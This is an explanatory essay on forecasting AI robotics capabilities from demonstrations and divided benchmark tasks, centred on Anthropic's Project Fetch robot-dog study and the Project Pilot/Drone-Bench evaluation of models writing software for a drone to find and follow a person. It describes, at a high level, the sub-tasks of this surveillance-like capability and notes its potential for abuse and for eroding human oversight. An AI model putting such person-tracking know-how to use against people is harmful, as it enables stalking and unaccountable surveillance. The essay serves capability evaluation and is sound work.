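# Forecasting what AI will soon do in the physical world from demonstrations and divided tasks

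## What is being forecast, and from what evidence?

Capability forecasting means predicting when AI systems will be able to do things they cannot do yet. One branch deals with physical work, such as flying a drone, walking a robot down a corridor or putting a plate on a stove. Evaluators film an AI system attempting a job on a real machine, divide the job into parts they can test many times, track the scores on those parts from model to model, and infer when AI will be able to do the whole job. The main example is Project Pilot, published in July 2026 by the AI developer Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that builds tests for AI models. In it, language models write software that flies a small drone through an office to find and follow a person. Andon Labs turned the job into a benchmark (a fixed set of scored tests) called Drone-Bench.

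The evaluator knows that a model cannot do some physical job today and must forecast whether the best model in six months will still fail at it. Today's result alone is weak evidence. A score of 40 percent supports a very different forecast if the best model of a year ago scored 5 percent than if it scored 38 percent.

Experts can badly misjudge how soon robots will manage a task. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published fifteen household challenges for humanoid robots, including opening a door with a key. He tried to pick tasks that robots could not yet do but soon would, and he expected the easiest to take a month or two and the hardest a year to a year and a half. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, completed eleven of the fifteen in about three months. In an interview for Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson attributed his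 mistake to assuming that turning a key or spreading peanut butter required a sense of touch, when cameras and more training examples were enough.

How wrong Holson was depends on what he was forecasting. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey for the research group Epoch AI, puts the average reliability of Physical Intelligence's robot on these tasks at around 52 percent. That is enough to film a successful attempt, but too low to be much use in a kitchen. Holson himself pointed out that Waymo's cars were driving on public roads in 2009 and that he could not buy a ride in one until 2024. A forecast therefore has to specify a time horizon and an event: a first success, success on most attempts, or a product that people can buy. "Near-term" here means from a few months to about two years, which is long enough for several new models to appear while the machine and the job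 stay recognisably the same.

### Three ways for an AI system to run a machine

A *coding agent* is a language model that writes, runs and corrects software by itself. When it programs a robot, the model runs before the robot moves or between movements, and the program then runs as fast as the robot needs. Drone-Bench tests models in this role. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) describes two advantages of written controllers: they can be moved to a new task without robot-specific training data, and a person can read and edit them before they run.

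*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine combinations of model and supporting software on 25 tasks with a simulated two-armed robot, such as stacking objects or handing them from one arm to the other. The agents looked through the robot's cameras, judged where things were, issued commands or wrote programs, and revised them after seeing what happened. Success rates ranged from 2.7 percent of attempts to 73.3 percent for the strongest combination, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra working in the company's Codex coding tool.

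Such numbers depend on how much help people have built into the commands the model may use. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve older models on seven tasks, varying the commands available. The models did well when they had ready-made commands that each combined many steps, but succeeded less often as the researchers removed these and left only elementary operations.

A *robot policy* is a network trained to turn sensor readings directly into movements, without anyone writing out rules. As Holson describes it, a person steers the robot through a task by remote control hundreds of times, and the network learns the task from the recordings. General-purpose policies need a great many recordings; one open model, OpenVLA, learned from 970,000 recorded robot movements, according to Lyu and colleagues. Physical Intelligence, which builds robot policies, argues that people cannot program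 such skills at all because they do not consciously understand how they hold a knife or wipe with a sponge. The *CodeActionBench* scores are some evidence against that argument, but weaker evidence than they might seem, because the agents only chose where the hand should go and shared software worked out how to move the joints.

These policies are becoming more versatile. In July 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2, which controls a humanoid's whole body and can adapt to a new machine in a few hours. But it is slow and clumsy at the most delicate tasks, according to DeepMind's own figures, as reported in The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*.

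In *direct control* the language model chooses each movement while the machine is running. It receives a picture, chooses a move, waits for the machine to carry it out, and receives another picture. *I gave Claude a $100 drone and some instructions* (Oleksandr Gorpynich, December 2026) describes a small example. Anthropic's model Claude received a copy of a picture that hung on a wall in the room. It had to take off, look around and move the drone until the picture was in the centre of the camera view. Ordinary software between Claude and the drone blocked any move that would end too close to an obstacle, and checked Claude's claims to have found the picture.

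Gorpynich measured about half a second to fetch a camera image, a tenth of a second to estimate distances from it, and 5.6 seconds for Claude to make a decision. The drone then took two or three seconds to move, so each step lasted about nine seconds, most of it spent waiting for Claude. The delay doesn't matter when the target is a picture on a wall, but a person walking at a little over a metre per second would move about ten metres during each step. Gorpynich calls the project a rudimentary proof of concept, and his account includes two videos but no success rate.

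Andon Labs had the same problem. In the discussion under *should we be worried about how good ai is getting at coding*, the forum post that announced Drone-Bench, a reader asked whether the test was too rigidly structured. The reply explained that models weren't allowed to pick one movement at a time because the drone became far too slow to follow anyone and the models were really bad at it.

The gap is even wider for machines that must balance. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) calculates that driving a legged robot's joints in real time takes roughly 83 decisions per second. The models tested made between 0.2 and 0.4, which is at least two hundred times too slow. The researchers therefore paused the simulation while the model was thinking, to see what it could do if speed were not a problem. Delay matters much less for a robot arm on a fixed base, because it will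 not fall over while it waits.

In *Robot-Use Agents*, Isola (2026) wrote in September that the old objections to direct control of robots (too slow, poor at judging space, weak on cause and effect) were "starting to melt away" with the newest models. Isola also acknowledged that robots controlled this way still perform far worse than purpose-built systems.

### Why a forecast for one arrangement may fail for another

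Each arrangement has a different obstacle. A coding agent improves as models get better at writing and debugging software, which AI companies pursue for reasons unrelated to robots. Direct control needs faster models. A robot policy needs more recordings, and Holson estimates that each step towards handling new tables, lighting or socks takes about ten times more data. A year of rapid progress in coding could therefore improve the other two very little.

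Berman and colleagues have the most direct evidence, because they connected the same models to the same robots in several ways. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 wrote good programs for balancing a four-legged robot, but both fell far behind when they had to control its motors directly. In a pinball-like game that no model had seen before, only GPT-5.4 consistently trained a competent policy, though it did relatively poorly with the other methods. Ranking the models by one method would therefore have given the wrong order for another. Successive generations improved most steadily at giving high-level instructions to an existing robot policy, and much less evenly at controlling the motors.

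The pinball result also shows that these categories overlap. A coding agent can train a robot policy, and a language model can supervise one, accepting some of its proposed movements and overriding others. A forecaster then has to identify which component does the hard part. In Project Fetch, an earlier Anthropic experiment, Claude learned to operate a robot dog, but Anthropic noted that none of the tasks involved low-level control of the robot's body.

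How quickly a new ability would spread also depends on the kind of model that has it. Isola notes that robot policies mostly run on the robot itself and must be adapted to each type of robot, so they spread slowly and deliberately. If a general model could steer well by direct control, any robot with an internet connection could use it, perhaps after a software update. Most robots might then be able to do a task months, rather than many years, after the best robot could.

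### Demonstrations and repeatable tests

A *demonstration* is a run of the whole job on real hardware, usually done once or a few times. It is the best evidence that something is possible, because it includes the real sensors, delays and walls. It is also expensive. *X2Real* (2026), which presents a simulation benchmark for robot policies, lists what each real-robot trial requires: access to the robot, often someone to arrange and reset the scene, someone to watch for danger, and someone to judge the result. Researchers therefore run few trials. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) gives 20 to 30 real-world trials as typical for comparing two policies that handle objects, and *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) gives a range of 10 to 60. Ten successes in twenty trials are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 30 to 70 percent, a range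 too wide to show whether this year's model improved on last year's.

Selective publication further weakens demonstrations as evidence. If a robot succeeds one time in twenty, a team that films twenty attempts has a 64 percent chance of catching at least one success (one minus 0.95 to the twentieth power). If the team publishes only that clip, viewers cannot tell this robot from one that never fails. Rivière and Denain say that most robotics demonstrations are short, heavily edited clips, and they single out a one-hour uncut video of a package-sorting robot as a notable exception. A demonstration is still evidence that something can happen, but any stronger claim requires a count of the failures.

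A repeatable test fixes the task, the rules and the scoring so that evaluators can run it many times on many models, usually in simulation. Lyu and colleagues ran 675 attempts, and a hidden program judged each one by what physically happened, without telling the agent the verdict. Fu and colleagues ran 100 trials of each task at each level of difficulty. They could then plot success against each model's release date, and a forecast starts from a plot like that. Such a plot is much harder to make from demonstrations, because someone would have to bring back the old models and set up the room again for each one.

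The drawback is that these tests are simpler than the real world. Lyu and colleagues used one fixed arrangement of objects for each task, and they say that the number of tasks solved measures performance on those arrangements and not on new ones. Berman and colleagues stopped the clock, which removed a delay that would make the same model fail on a real legged robot. Test designers can restore some of the variety. In November, Artificial Analysis (2026) released a test in which language models control a simulated humanoid. A model practises each task five times, keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and then faces ten new scenes, still simulated, with different rooms and lighting.

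### Putting the two together

Suppose a robot has to make a cup of tea. Evaluators divide the job into filling the kettle, boiling the water, pouring it and carrying the cup to the table. Each of these is a *sub-task*, a part of the job that they test and score separately. A person steering the same robot by remote control pours without spilling in 18 of 20 attempts. That 90 percent is the *baseline*, the reference performance that a model must match to pass. A model released in January pours cleanly in 30 percent of attempts, one from April in 70 percent and one from June in 60 percent. The *frontier score* is the best score that any model had reached by a given date, so it never falls. Here it is 30 percent in January and 70 percent in both April and June. In an *end-to-end* run, the robot does the whole job, from empty kettle to cup on the table, without anyone stepping in.

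A stricter baseline pushes the forecast date back without any change in the models. *CaP-X* took its baseline from seven of its authors, each with at least two years of experience programming robots. They revised their programs until these succeeded 88.5 percent of the time on average, while the models got one try. Andon Labs took its baseline from people working with coding agents, reasoning that few programmers now work without them.

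Project Pilot combines the two kinds of evidence. Anthropic describes the method as pairing real flights with "replicable evaluations" of the constituent tasks, to review models' progress so far and "project their capabilities in the near future". The Andon Labs team first used its own software on a real drone to show that the whole job was possible. It then rebuilt the parts of the job as software tests, ran fifteen models through them, and had the best of these models fly the real drone. Repeating the tests across models gives the trend, and the flights check that the tests reflect real ability. By Anthropic's reasoning, a model that matched the baseline on every sub-task should be able to do the whole job at least as well as the Andon Labs team did. That inference depends on the list of sub-tasks, which Anthropic calls only "likely to be sufficient". If the list omits something the job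 requires, a model can pass every test and still be unable to do the job on a real drone.

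## What did repeating the robot-dog experiment show?

Before Project Pilot, Anthropic tried a simpler way to measure progress. It ran a demonstration in which the task was to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball, and less than a year later it repeated most of the demonstration with a newer model. All the work took place on real robots, so there were very few runs.

### Phase one: people with and without Claude

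Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) was an uplift study, an experiment that randomly assigns some participants to use AI and measures how much better they do than the rest. In August 2025, eight Anthropic researchers and engineers spent a day in a warehouse with two robot dogs. None had much experience with robots. Four worked with Claude, and the other four could use only the internet and each other's help.

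Each team first used the manufacturer's controller to steer its dog and bring the ball back to a patch of fake grass, mainly to get used to the robot. Next, without that controller, the teams had to connect their own computers to the dog's camera and lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light), write a program to steer the dog, and use that program to fetch the ball. In the last stage the dog had to fetch the ball with nobody steering, so the teams needed a way to plot the dog's position and a program to detect the ball. The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long.

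Claude helped most with connecting to the robot. There were several ways to connect, and some of the advice online was wrong. The team without Claude believed a false claim, discarded the easiest method and still had no connection at lunch. The organisers eventually gave that team a hint, so the measured gap between the teams is probably smaller than it would have been without the hint.

The team without Claude was faster at two tasks, writing the steering program and plotting the dog's position. Its steering program was clumsier to use because it showed occasional still pictures, while the other team's showed live video. On the position task, the team with Claude had an almost correct answer in about the same time as the other team, but the coordinates were flipped. Instead of flipping them back, the team tried a completely different approach, which failed, and later returned to fix the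 original.

Two teams on one day are a very small sample, as Anthropic acknowledged, and luck clearly played a part. The team with Claude was faster even in the first stage, before anyone had used Claude, because it happened to get the only standalone controller while the others had to download a phone app. The volunteers were also unusual in that they used Claude every day at work, and those who had to work without it said how strange that felt. Anthropic expects the difference to be smaller among people less familiar with AI.

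These results measured how much Claude helped people. A check before the event was more useful for forecasting what Claude could do alone. Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's best model at the time, tried the job by itself and failed. Like the team without Claude, it got stuck on connecting to the robot. Simulation results had also suggested that models were not ready. In the Claude 4 system card, a document of test results published with the release, Anthropic reported a test in which models had to train a simulated four-legged robot. Opus 4 scored 1.25 in one run, above the pass mark of 1, but generally stayed well below it.

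### Phase two: Claude alone

In June, *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reported on a second phase without human teams. Claude Opus 4.7 worked as a coding agent in three trials. A researcher plugged a laptop into the dog, typed the first prompt, approved Claude's commands and let Claude move on from one task to the next.

The researchers dropped two of the eight tasks. One required using the manufacturer's controller, which Claude could not hold. The other required a person to fetch the ball using Claude's steering program, which would have timed the person rather than Claude, though the researchers did check that the program worked. The table shows the results alongside those from 2025.

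| Task | Team without Claude | Team with Claude | Opus 4.7 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the ball with the manufacturer's controller | Done | Done | Dropped |
| Connect to the camera | Done | Done | Done |
| Connect to the lidar | Done, near the end of the day | Done | Done |
| Write a steering program | Done, faster than the other team | Done | Done |
| Fetch the ball with that program | Done | Done | Dropped |
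| Plot the dog's position | Done, faster than the other team | Done | Done |
| Detect the ball | Not done | Done | Done |
| Fetch the ball with nobody steering | Not done | Not done | Not done |
| Time for the four tasks that all completed | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | 9 minutes 35 seconds |
| Time for those four plus detecting the ball | – | 264 minutes | 12 minutes 7 seconds |
| Lines of code | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |

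On the four shared tasks, Opus 4.7 was about 38 times faster than the team without Claude and 19 times faster than the team with it. It was at least ten times faster on every task that at least one team had completed, not only on the connection problems. Subtracting one total from the other shows that detecting the ball took the team with Claude 83 minutes and Opus 4.7 about two and a half minutes.

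Opus 4.7 quickly found the best way to connect to the robot dog, and much of its code worked the first time. It chose an outdated method for detecting the ball, which probably explains why one trial of that task took much longer than the others, but it worked around the problem. It also wrote about a tenth as much code as the 2025 team with Claude, whose four members each followed their own ideas with their own copy of Claude. Using AI evidently doesn't have to lead to such sprawling code.

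Anthropic had made no concerted effort to improve its models at robotics, and Ilie and colleagues attribute the gains to general scaling. That fits the expectation that coding agents will get better at operating machines as they get better at writing software.

The speed ratios compare a model with people who were learning to use the robot that day, not with an older model, so they don't measure a rate of progress. Opus 4.1 never got past connecting to the robot, so there is no earlier time to compare. The only two results for Claude working alone are that it got stuck at the start in August 2025 and completed five of six tasks in June 2026. Phase two tested only Opus 4.7, so an earlier model such as Opus 4.5 or 4.6 might have managed the same tasks months before. Two results are too few to show whether the ability grew steadily or arrived all at once, which is one reason Anthropic's *Project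 Pilot* reproduced its sub-tasks in software, where many models could attempt them.

### Why the ball was still too hard

The ratios also leave out the task that Opus 4.7 failed, because an unfinished task has no completion time. Claude's program could move the dog behind the ball and line it up to push the ball back, but it controlled the pushes poorly and did not return the ball. The team with Claude had failed at about the same point in 2025.

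People steering the dog by hand could do it after some practice. They saw when the ball had gone off course, worked out how their last command had caused that, and adjusted the next one. Engineers call this closed-loop control, where the result of each action feeds into the next. The five tasks that Opus 4.7 completed require much less of it. Detecting a ball in a picture doesn't move the ball, but a slightly crooked push sends it somewhere new, and the next push has to correct for the error.

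An Anthropic researcher with more robotics experience than the volunteers programmed the dog to fetch the ball by itself, so the robot itself was not the obstacle.

Berman and colleagues saw related failures when language models steered the same type of robot dog through an office. Every model failed to complete a loop of the hallways. Some walked past a turning, and others acted as if they had turned when they hadn't. Opus 4.6 once located a small trash can left of the centre of its view, judged the way clear, and walked the dog into the can. In simulation, Opus 4.7 scored 24 points higher than Opus 4.6 at noticing and correcting an incomplete turn, but only 3 percent at finding a way around invisible walls, compared with 15 percent for Opus 4.6. These models were choosing movements during the run, so the results are only indirect evidence about the programs Claude writes. Still, they suggest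 that the skills involved in the missing step do not all improve together.

Progress on a step can also stall for a long time and then become rapid. In *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), Playground, a company that evaluates robot controllers, rates them by their odds of beating an older robot policy, π0. It found no measurable progress on tasks that need precision between August 2025 and August 2026, but the leading system's odds on those tasks rose 21-fold in the next three months. A forecast of another flat year would have been badly wrong by November. The index is a good reason not to treat one failure in June as a sign of a lasting barrier, though it does not show when Claude will fetch a ball.

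The agent might handle the delicate part by training a robot policy for it. *Cléo* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that builds a simulation, generates data in it, trains a policy and repeats the process until the policy works on a real robot. The process uses no recordings of people doing the task. The agent reasons slowly during development, and the robot then runs a fast policy that can react in real time. Project Fetch did not require Claude to train such a policy.

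### Does help come before autonomy?

In 2025 Anthropic drew a rule of thumb from the first phase, that "uplift often precedes autonomy". Its example was programming, where people once gave AI bits of code to debug and now give it whole tasks. Ilie and colleagues extended the rule to three steps, in which models first help people, then people help models, and finally models can largely do the work themselves. They report the same pattern in cybersecurity.

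A forecaster could use the rule by finding jobs that people do much better with a model's help and expecting models to do those jobs alone later. It would count against the rule if a model did a job alone without ever having been much help with it, or if models helped with a job for many years without learning to do it alone. The second kind of case can never refute the rule as it stands, because a defender can always say that autonomy hasn't arrived yet. A single case of the first kind can't refute it either, because the rule is qualified by "often".

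A fair test would count how many of the tasks with a large benefit the models could do alone by a set deadline, say eighteen months after an uplift study. It would do the same for the tasks where the study had found little benefit. If models mastered both groups equally often, the size of the benefit would be no use for forecasting.

Project Fetch contains a small version of this test, and the rule does not do especially well. In 2025, Claude greatly helped its team connect to the sensors and detect the ball, and Opus 4.7 later did both tasks alone. But Opus 4.7 also wrote the steering program and plotted the dog's position alone, and the team without Claude had been faster at those two tasks. Claude had also helped its team get closer to autonomous fetching, which Opus 4.7 still could not do. The amount of help in 2025 was therefore not a good guide to which task would remain unsolved. A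 defender of the rule could reply that Claude did help with the steering program, since the result was easier to use, or that the rule applies to whole jobs and not to their parts. Both replies are reasonable, but they make it easier to identify help in hindsight than to predict anything from it.

The experiment did not include the middle step, in which people help models. In phase one people led and Claude assisted, and in phase two Claude worked alone apart from the approvals. To observe the middle step, researchers would have to let Claude lead, let a person step in when it got stuck, and count the interventions. If that count fell from one model to the next, it would be a better early warning than the uplift.

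A stronger model can also be a worse helper. On forty simulated kitchen tasks, Berman and colleagues found that every language model they tested lowered a robot policy's success rate when supervising it. Claude Mythos Preview was the best at controlling the robot directly, although it succeeded only 5.5 percent of the time. Yet it was a worse supervisor than the older Opus 4.5 and 4.6 because it too often overrode suggestions that would have worked. Anthropic's rule is about helping people, so this result doesn't contradict it. But it shows that helping and working alone are separate abilities, and a forecaster has to measure both.

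### A forecast without a date

Anthropic ended its 2025 account by forecasting that a world in which AI models can work with previously unknown hardware "is coming soon". It also wrote that "timelines are unclear", because nobody knew how fast models would improve or how much slow trial and error in the physical world would hold them back.

Seven months later, phase two seemed to bear out this forecast. A strict judge could disagree, since the robot dog was an off-the-shelf product that was well documented online, and Claude did not finish the job. We can't settle which reading is right, because Anthropic specified neither a date nor what would count as success. The forecast said only "soon", so it could still have been defended if Claude had been stuck on the connection in 2027.

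Older robot forecasts were often less accurate but easier to judge. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) recall two of them in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*. In 1983, a Wall Street analyst said the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and in 2005, a South Korean minister predicted that every South Korean household would have a robot by 2020. Both were too optimistic, and later forecasters can learn from how far off they were.

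In November 2025 Anthropic could have forecast that by the end of June 2026 a Claude model, working alone, would connect to this dog's camera and lidar within an hour in at least two of three trials. Judging by phase two, that forecast would have been right, but a forecast that the model would also fetch the ball would have been wrong. A probability on each would have shown whether Anthropic expected Claude to manage the connection before it could fetch the ball.

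The second phase came closer to a testable forecast. Ilie and colleagues think it "very likely" that current Claude models could program the dog to fetch the ball, given more time and more supporting software. This forecast specifies the models and the task, but it needs a limit on the extra help, because otherwise an expert could do the hard part and the success would still be credited to Claude. They also plan to watch whether models can fetch the ball as quickly and reliably as they did the other tasks. Opus 4.7 averaged about two and a half minutes per task over three trials, which provides a standard to meet, but they don't give a date by which they expect a model to meet it.

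## How was a drone flight divided into repeatable tests?

For Project Pilot, Anthropic and Andon Labs chose the task of finding and following a person with a drone, a simple version of a task used in aerial surveillance. It has clearer practical uses than making a robot dog fetch a beach ball.

Rescuers could use this ability to look for missing people, and police could use it lawfully. Anthropic also warns that authorities could exceed their powers with it and that private individuals without oversight could abuse it. The equipment is cheap enough for any of these uses. OODA Loop's *AI wrote the code to make a $100 drone stalk a person*, a brief on a press report about the evaluation, describes an inexpensive consumer drone running programs that people had built with widely available AI models.

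Holder's *Drone Bench* had already taken up the idea of testing language models on drones. It argued in early 2026 that drones would be among the first machines these models would use to act on the physical world, and that people should track both the technology's limits and how bad actors might use it. Holder's test, DroneBench, is a separate project despite the name. It measures lower-level skills, such as working out how an unfamiliar machine responds to commands and then steering it to a chosen point.

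Andon Labs created Drone-Bench in consultation with Anthropic and ran the evaluations itself. The two companies had worked together before on Project Vend, in which AI models ran a small shop. The podcast Latent Space interviewed Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund of Andon Labs about that project and several others, including an AI-run shop with human employees and Butter-Bench, a test of how well language models can direct robots.

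Anthropic had no access to Drone-Bench, so it could not train Claude on the exact problems. That matters because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first. But Anthropic did advise on the design and published the results jointly with Andon Labs. Anthropic does not mention in its account who paid for the work. Andon Labs' announcement, *should we be worried about how good ai is getting at coding*, describes the benchmark as "independent but based on Project Pilot". That is fair with respect to control of the test, but Andon Labs was still working closely with one of the three developers whose models it ranked.

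### The five sub-tasks

Algorithms already exist for every part of this job. According to Anthropic, the hard part for a model is understanding what each problem requires, finding existing software that can help, adapting it to this drone and office, and making it all work in real time. Andon Labs divided the job into five sub-tasks, most of which depend on the result of an earlier one.

In *Reconstruct*, the AI model has to write software that turns videos of the office into a 3D model. It also has to write a function that slices the 3D model into an obstacle map, a flat plan of the places where the drone would hit something. Every later step that involves getting from one place to another relies on this map.

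*Localize* finds the drone on that map. The software receives the drone's current camera view and a set of earlier video frames with known poses. A frame's pose is where the camera was and which way it pointed when it recorded the frame. The software matches the current view against those frames and returns a position.

*Navigate* takes the obstacle map and those positions, plans a path to another room and flies it. It has to call Localize continuously during the flight because the drone doesn't move exactly as commanded. Without those calls, if the drone flew 5 percent too far, the program's estimate of its position would be off by a metre after 20 metres, which is roughly the width of a doorway.

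*Detect* starts once the drone has reached a room. The software receives the live video and a reference photo of the person's face. For each frame, it returns a bounding box, which is a rectangle around that person.

*Follow* uses the boxes to steer the drone. It has to keep the person centred in the picture and at a stable distance as they move, and find them again if they leave the picture. If Detect returns a box around the wrong person, Follow will track that person even when Follow itself is working correctly.

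Reconstruct, Localize and Navigate all depend on the map, but Detect and Follow, as Anthropic describes them, do not use it. A model could therefore be excellent at recognising and following someone in the same room without being able to locate the door.

The map may not be necessary. The reader who found the test too rigid pointed out that someone looking for a person in a building would not survey it first. They would start walking, avoid obstacles as they met them, and form a mental map along the way. The reply cited the slowness of direct control, which is a good reason to have models write programs. But it only partly answers the reader, because a program could also start moving before it had a full map.

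The five sub-tasks are necessary for doing the job the way Andon Labs did it, though Anthropic describes them as necessary for the job itself. A model that found a different way might complete the job while still scoring badly on Reconstruct, and a forecaster waiting for that score to rise would notice late.

### How the software version works

Andon Labs reproduced each sub-task in a simulated office. Anthropic mentions ten simulations when it reports how consistently models pass. If fifteen models each ran five sub-tasks ten times, that would be 750 runs. With a real drone, each run would need a charged battery and a clear office, and Detect and Follow would also need a volunteer for the drone to follow.

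Testing the parts separately also requires deciding what input each part receives. If Navigate used the map that the same model had made in Reconstruct, a bad map would ruin both scores, and the evaluators couldn't tell whether the model was also bad at planning routes. Anthropic does not discuss this choice, but its results suggest that models received sound inputs, since Fable 5 passed Localize and Navigate in software even though it couldn't make an accurate map. The known poses in Localize suggest the same, because somebody had to supply them.

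The models work as coding agents. A model writes code for the sub-task and submits it, and the code then runs in the simulation. Submissions seem to be limited, since Anthropic writes about "burning" one, so it helps to find mistakes before submitting. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 increasingly did this by running its own analysis first.

In one case, Fable 5 needed to know how the drone's camera was mounted. It took a video from the simulation, isolated the floor, and picked out the grout lines between the tiles. Parallel lines on a floor seem to meet in the distance, as railway tracks do, and how high they meet in the picture depends on how far the camera tilts up or down. Fable 5 extended the grout lines until they met and used that point to estimate the tilt to within four degrees.

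Four degrees is a useful but imprecise estimate. An error of that size shifts the apparent height of an object five metres away by about 35 centimetres. The example is interesting because the model measured a value it needed from material it already had, instead of guessing one and waiting to see whether the submission failed.

In another run, Fable 5 built a flat, top-down imitation of what it believed the Follow environment looked like and tested its program there first. The imitation differed from the real test environment, but it exposed some easy bugs and so saved a submission. This is closer to what a careful engineer does before a flight. It requires no special knowledge of drones and is a habit that would carry over from ordinary programming, which fits the explanation Ilie and colleagues gave for the progress on the robot dog.

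Both examples come from submissions that Anthropic chose to describe. It presents them as part of a trend but does not report how many submissions included such checks or whether those submissions scored higher. Someone could find out fairly easily by counting the checks in all fifteen models' submissions.

### What the baseline stands for

The people at Andon Labs who set the baseline used coding agents. Anthropic describes them as AI experts but not full-time roboticists, using a realistic set of modern tools. The baseline therefore represents what a competent team achieved with reasonable effort in 2026. A score below it doesn't mean that a model is worse than an unaided programmer, because Andon Labs never measured what an unaided programmer could do. Specialists with more time and the same coding agents could presumably write better software, so a model that passes the baseline has not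 reached the limit of what is possible.

Anthropic cares about this level because it affects human oversight. While a model is unreliable, keeping a person involved is an easy decision, because the person prevents expensive mistakes. Once the model alone does as well as a team of people with AI, the person starts to look like a cost. Anthropic compares this with programming, where people at first approved nearly every action a coding agent took but a few months later let agents do long tasks with little intervention. It expects similar pressure to reduce oversight of drones once models reliably pass the baseline, and argues that people should deliberately decide how much oversight to keep for each use.

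The pass mark is supposed to show when people will be tempted to step back. That is sensible to measure, but it makes the baseline depend on one team, the tools it used and when it did the work. Anthropic doesn't specify which coding agents the team used or how many hours it spent. If the same people repeated the exercise with a newer agent, they would probably write better software, and every model's percentage score would drop even though no model had changed. The scores are comparable over time only if Andon Labs keeps the baseline fixed.

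Anthropic also calls it the "human baseline" in places, which is misleading because the people it measures had AI to help them. Beating it is harder for a model than beating people who worked without AI.

The baseline has an advantage over most pass marks, since the designers of many benchmarks pick a number that seems high enough. The Andon Labs team flew the whole job with its own software, so a score of 100 percent corresponds to software that has worked in a real office at least once.

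OODA Loop describes a drone gliding through doorways and around lamps, "hands- and (mostly) human-free". That description fits the Andon Labs team's own software, which people and coding agents wrote together. The flight is easy to mistake for something a model did alone, but as of July 2026, no model working alone had produced software that could fly a drone this way.

### The scores in July 2026

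Andon Labs tested fifteen models: eight from OpenAI (GPT-4o, a November version of GPT-4o, o1, o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol), five from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5, 4.7 and 4.8, and Fable 5) and two from Google (Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro). They cover a little over two years of releases, starting with GPT-4o in May 2024. This is enough to follow the best score from one release to the next, but two models are too few to show much about Google's progress.

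Newer models generally got further on all five sub-tasks. They did best at Detect and Follow, and worst at Reconstruct and Localize. With Fable 5, the frontier score, which is based on the best of several runs, had passed the baseline on every sub-task except Reconstruct, where it was about 47 percent of the baseline. On average, Fable 5 reached the baseline on only three of the five.

The 47 percent is a score relative to what the Andon Labs team's software achieved, and that software wasn't perfect either. It is not the share of places the map got right, or the share of attempts that produced a good map. A map with this score also isn't necessarily about half as useful as the team's, because a drone needs the doorways to be where the map puts them. If a map gets the size and shape of every room right but puts one doorway a metre too far to the left, it might get a respectable score, but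 a drone following it could still hit the wall.

Mapping probably lags so far behind the other sub-tasks partly because the software has to combine many views into one consistent layout. An early mistake about the camera's position then distorts everything the software adds later. By contrast, it can recognise a person and keep them in view from what the camera shows at that moment.

Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2* tests a related ability without a drone. An agent receives about twenty photographs of an apartment's interior and must draw a floor plan showing the rooms, their connections and their relative sizes. It does this for fifty apartments in a row and can keep notes on what it has learned. The score measures how well the connections between rooms match the real ones, from 0 for random answers to 1 for a perfect plan. The human score is only 0.586, so people find this hard too.

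Six of the fifteen Drone-Bench models also appear on the *Blueprint-Bench 2* leaderboard, and Fable 5 ranks highest among them, as it did overall in Drone-Bench. Newer models from the same company are evidently not always better at working out how rooms fit together, since Opus 4.8 ranks below the older Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranks below GPT-5.5. The top score keeps rising, though, and later in 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon matched the human score exactly.

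This weakly supports the view that Reconstruct is difficult partly because of a general weakness in spatial reasoning, which new models are overcoming. The support is weak because a floor plan can have all the right connections and still be much too inaccurate to fly by, and because drawing a plan from photographs is a different task from writing mapping software. A model that never gets good at drawing plans might still produce good mapping software by choosing and adapting the right existing program.

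### Fable 5 on the real drone

Andon Labs then had Fable 5's software attempt the whole job in the real office. The software was noticeably better than the baseline at detecting and following a person. In a side-by-side video, the drone stays closer to the person with Fable 5's software than with the team's.

The drone couldn't get from one room to another. In the video of the attempt, it flies towards what the software had identified as a doorway and hits a wall. Anthropic traces the failure to errors in the reconstruction that compounded in Localize and Navigate. Better localisation would not necessarily have helped, because software that has the drone's exact position on a wrong map can still steer it into a wall.

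The team's software had completed the job, so it was possible with that drone in that office. The flight also matched the two clearest results of the software tests. Fable 5 did well at Detect and Follow both in simulation and in reality, and Anthropic attributes the crash to the sub-task on which the model had scored worst.

The evidence for Localize and Navigate is harder to interpret. Fable 5 had passed both in software, at least in its best runs, but the two together failed on the real drone. The bad map may well be the whole explanation, but real cameras, real air currents and the real drone's response to commands could also have contributed, and one failed flight can't separate these causes. Flying Fable 5's navigation software with the map from the team's own successful run would test whether the map was the only problem. If the drone still hit the wall, the software tests had been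 too easy. Anthropic doesn't report such a flight.

It also doesn't give the number of flights or any figures for how much better the detecting and following were. Fable 5's software might still lose the person more often than the team's over a long flight.

Anthropic acknowledges that the job was easier than real surveillance in several ways. The drone flew slowly in one office with a limited number of people, and Andon Labs did not test it outdoors or in large crowds. Anthropic regards the results as a real signal about the direction in which models are developing, but says that judging their operational ability would take more realistic and varied experiments.

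Anthropic interprets the crash rather optimistically. It calls accurate reconstruction "the missing piece" and expects the whole job to be suddenly within reach once a model can do that part. If that happens, someone who watched only the flights would see a drone hit a wall one month and complete the job some months later, and would take this for a leap. But the sub-task scores had already shown that most of the work was done. This is the main argument for dividing the job, and it depends on the other four parts continuing to work when they are connected to a good map.

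### The argument over publishing it

In the discussion under *should we be worried about how good ai is getting at coding*, the most serious objection concerned rivalry between countries. One reader warned that if published results showed one country was behind, it might make a deliberate effort to catch up, "turning something that was on nobody's ...".

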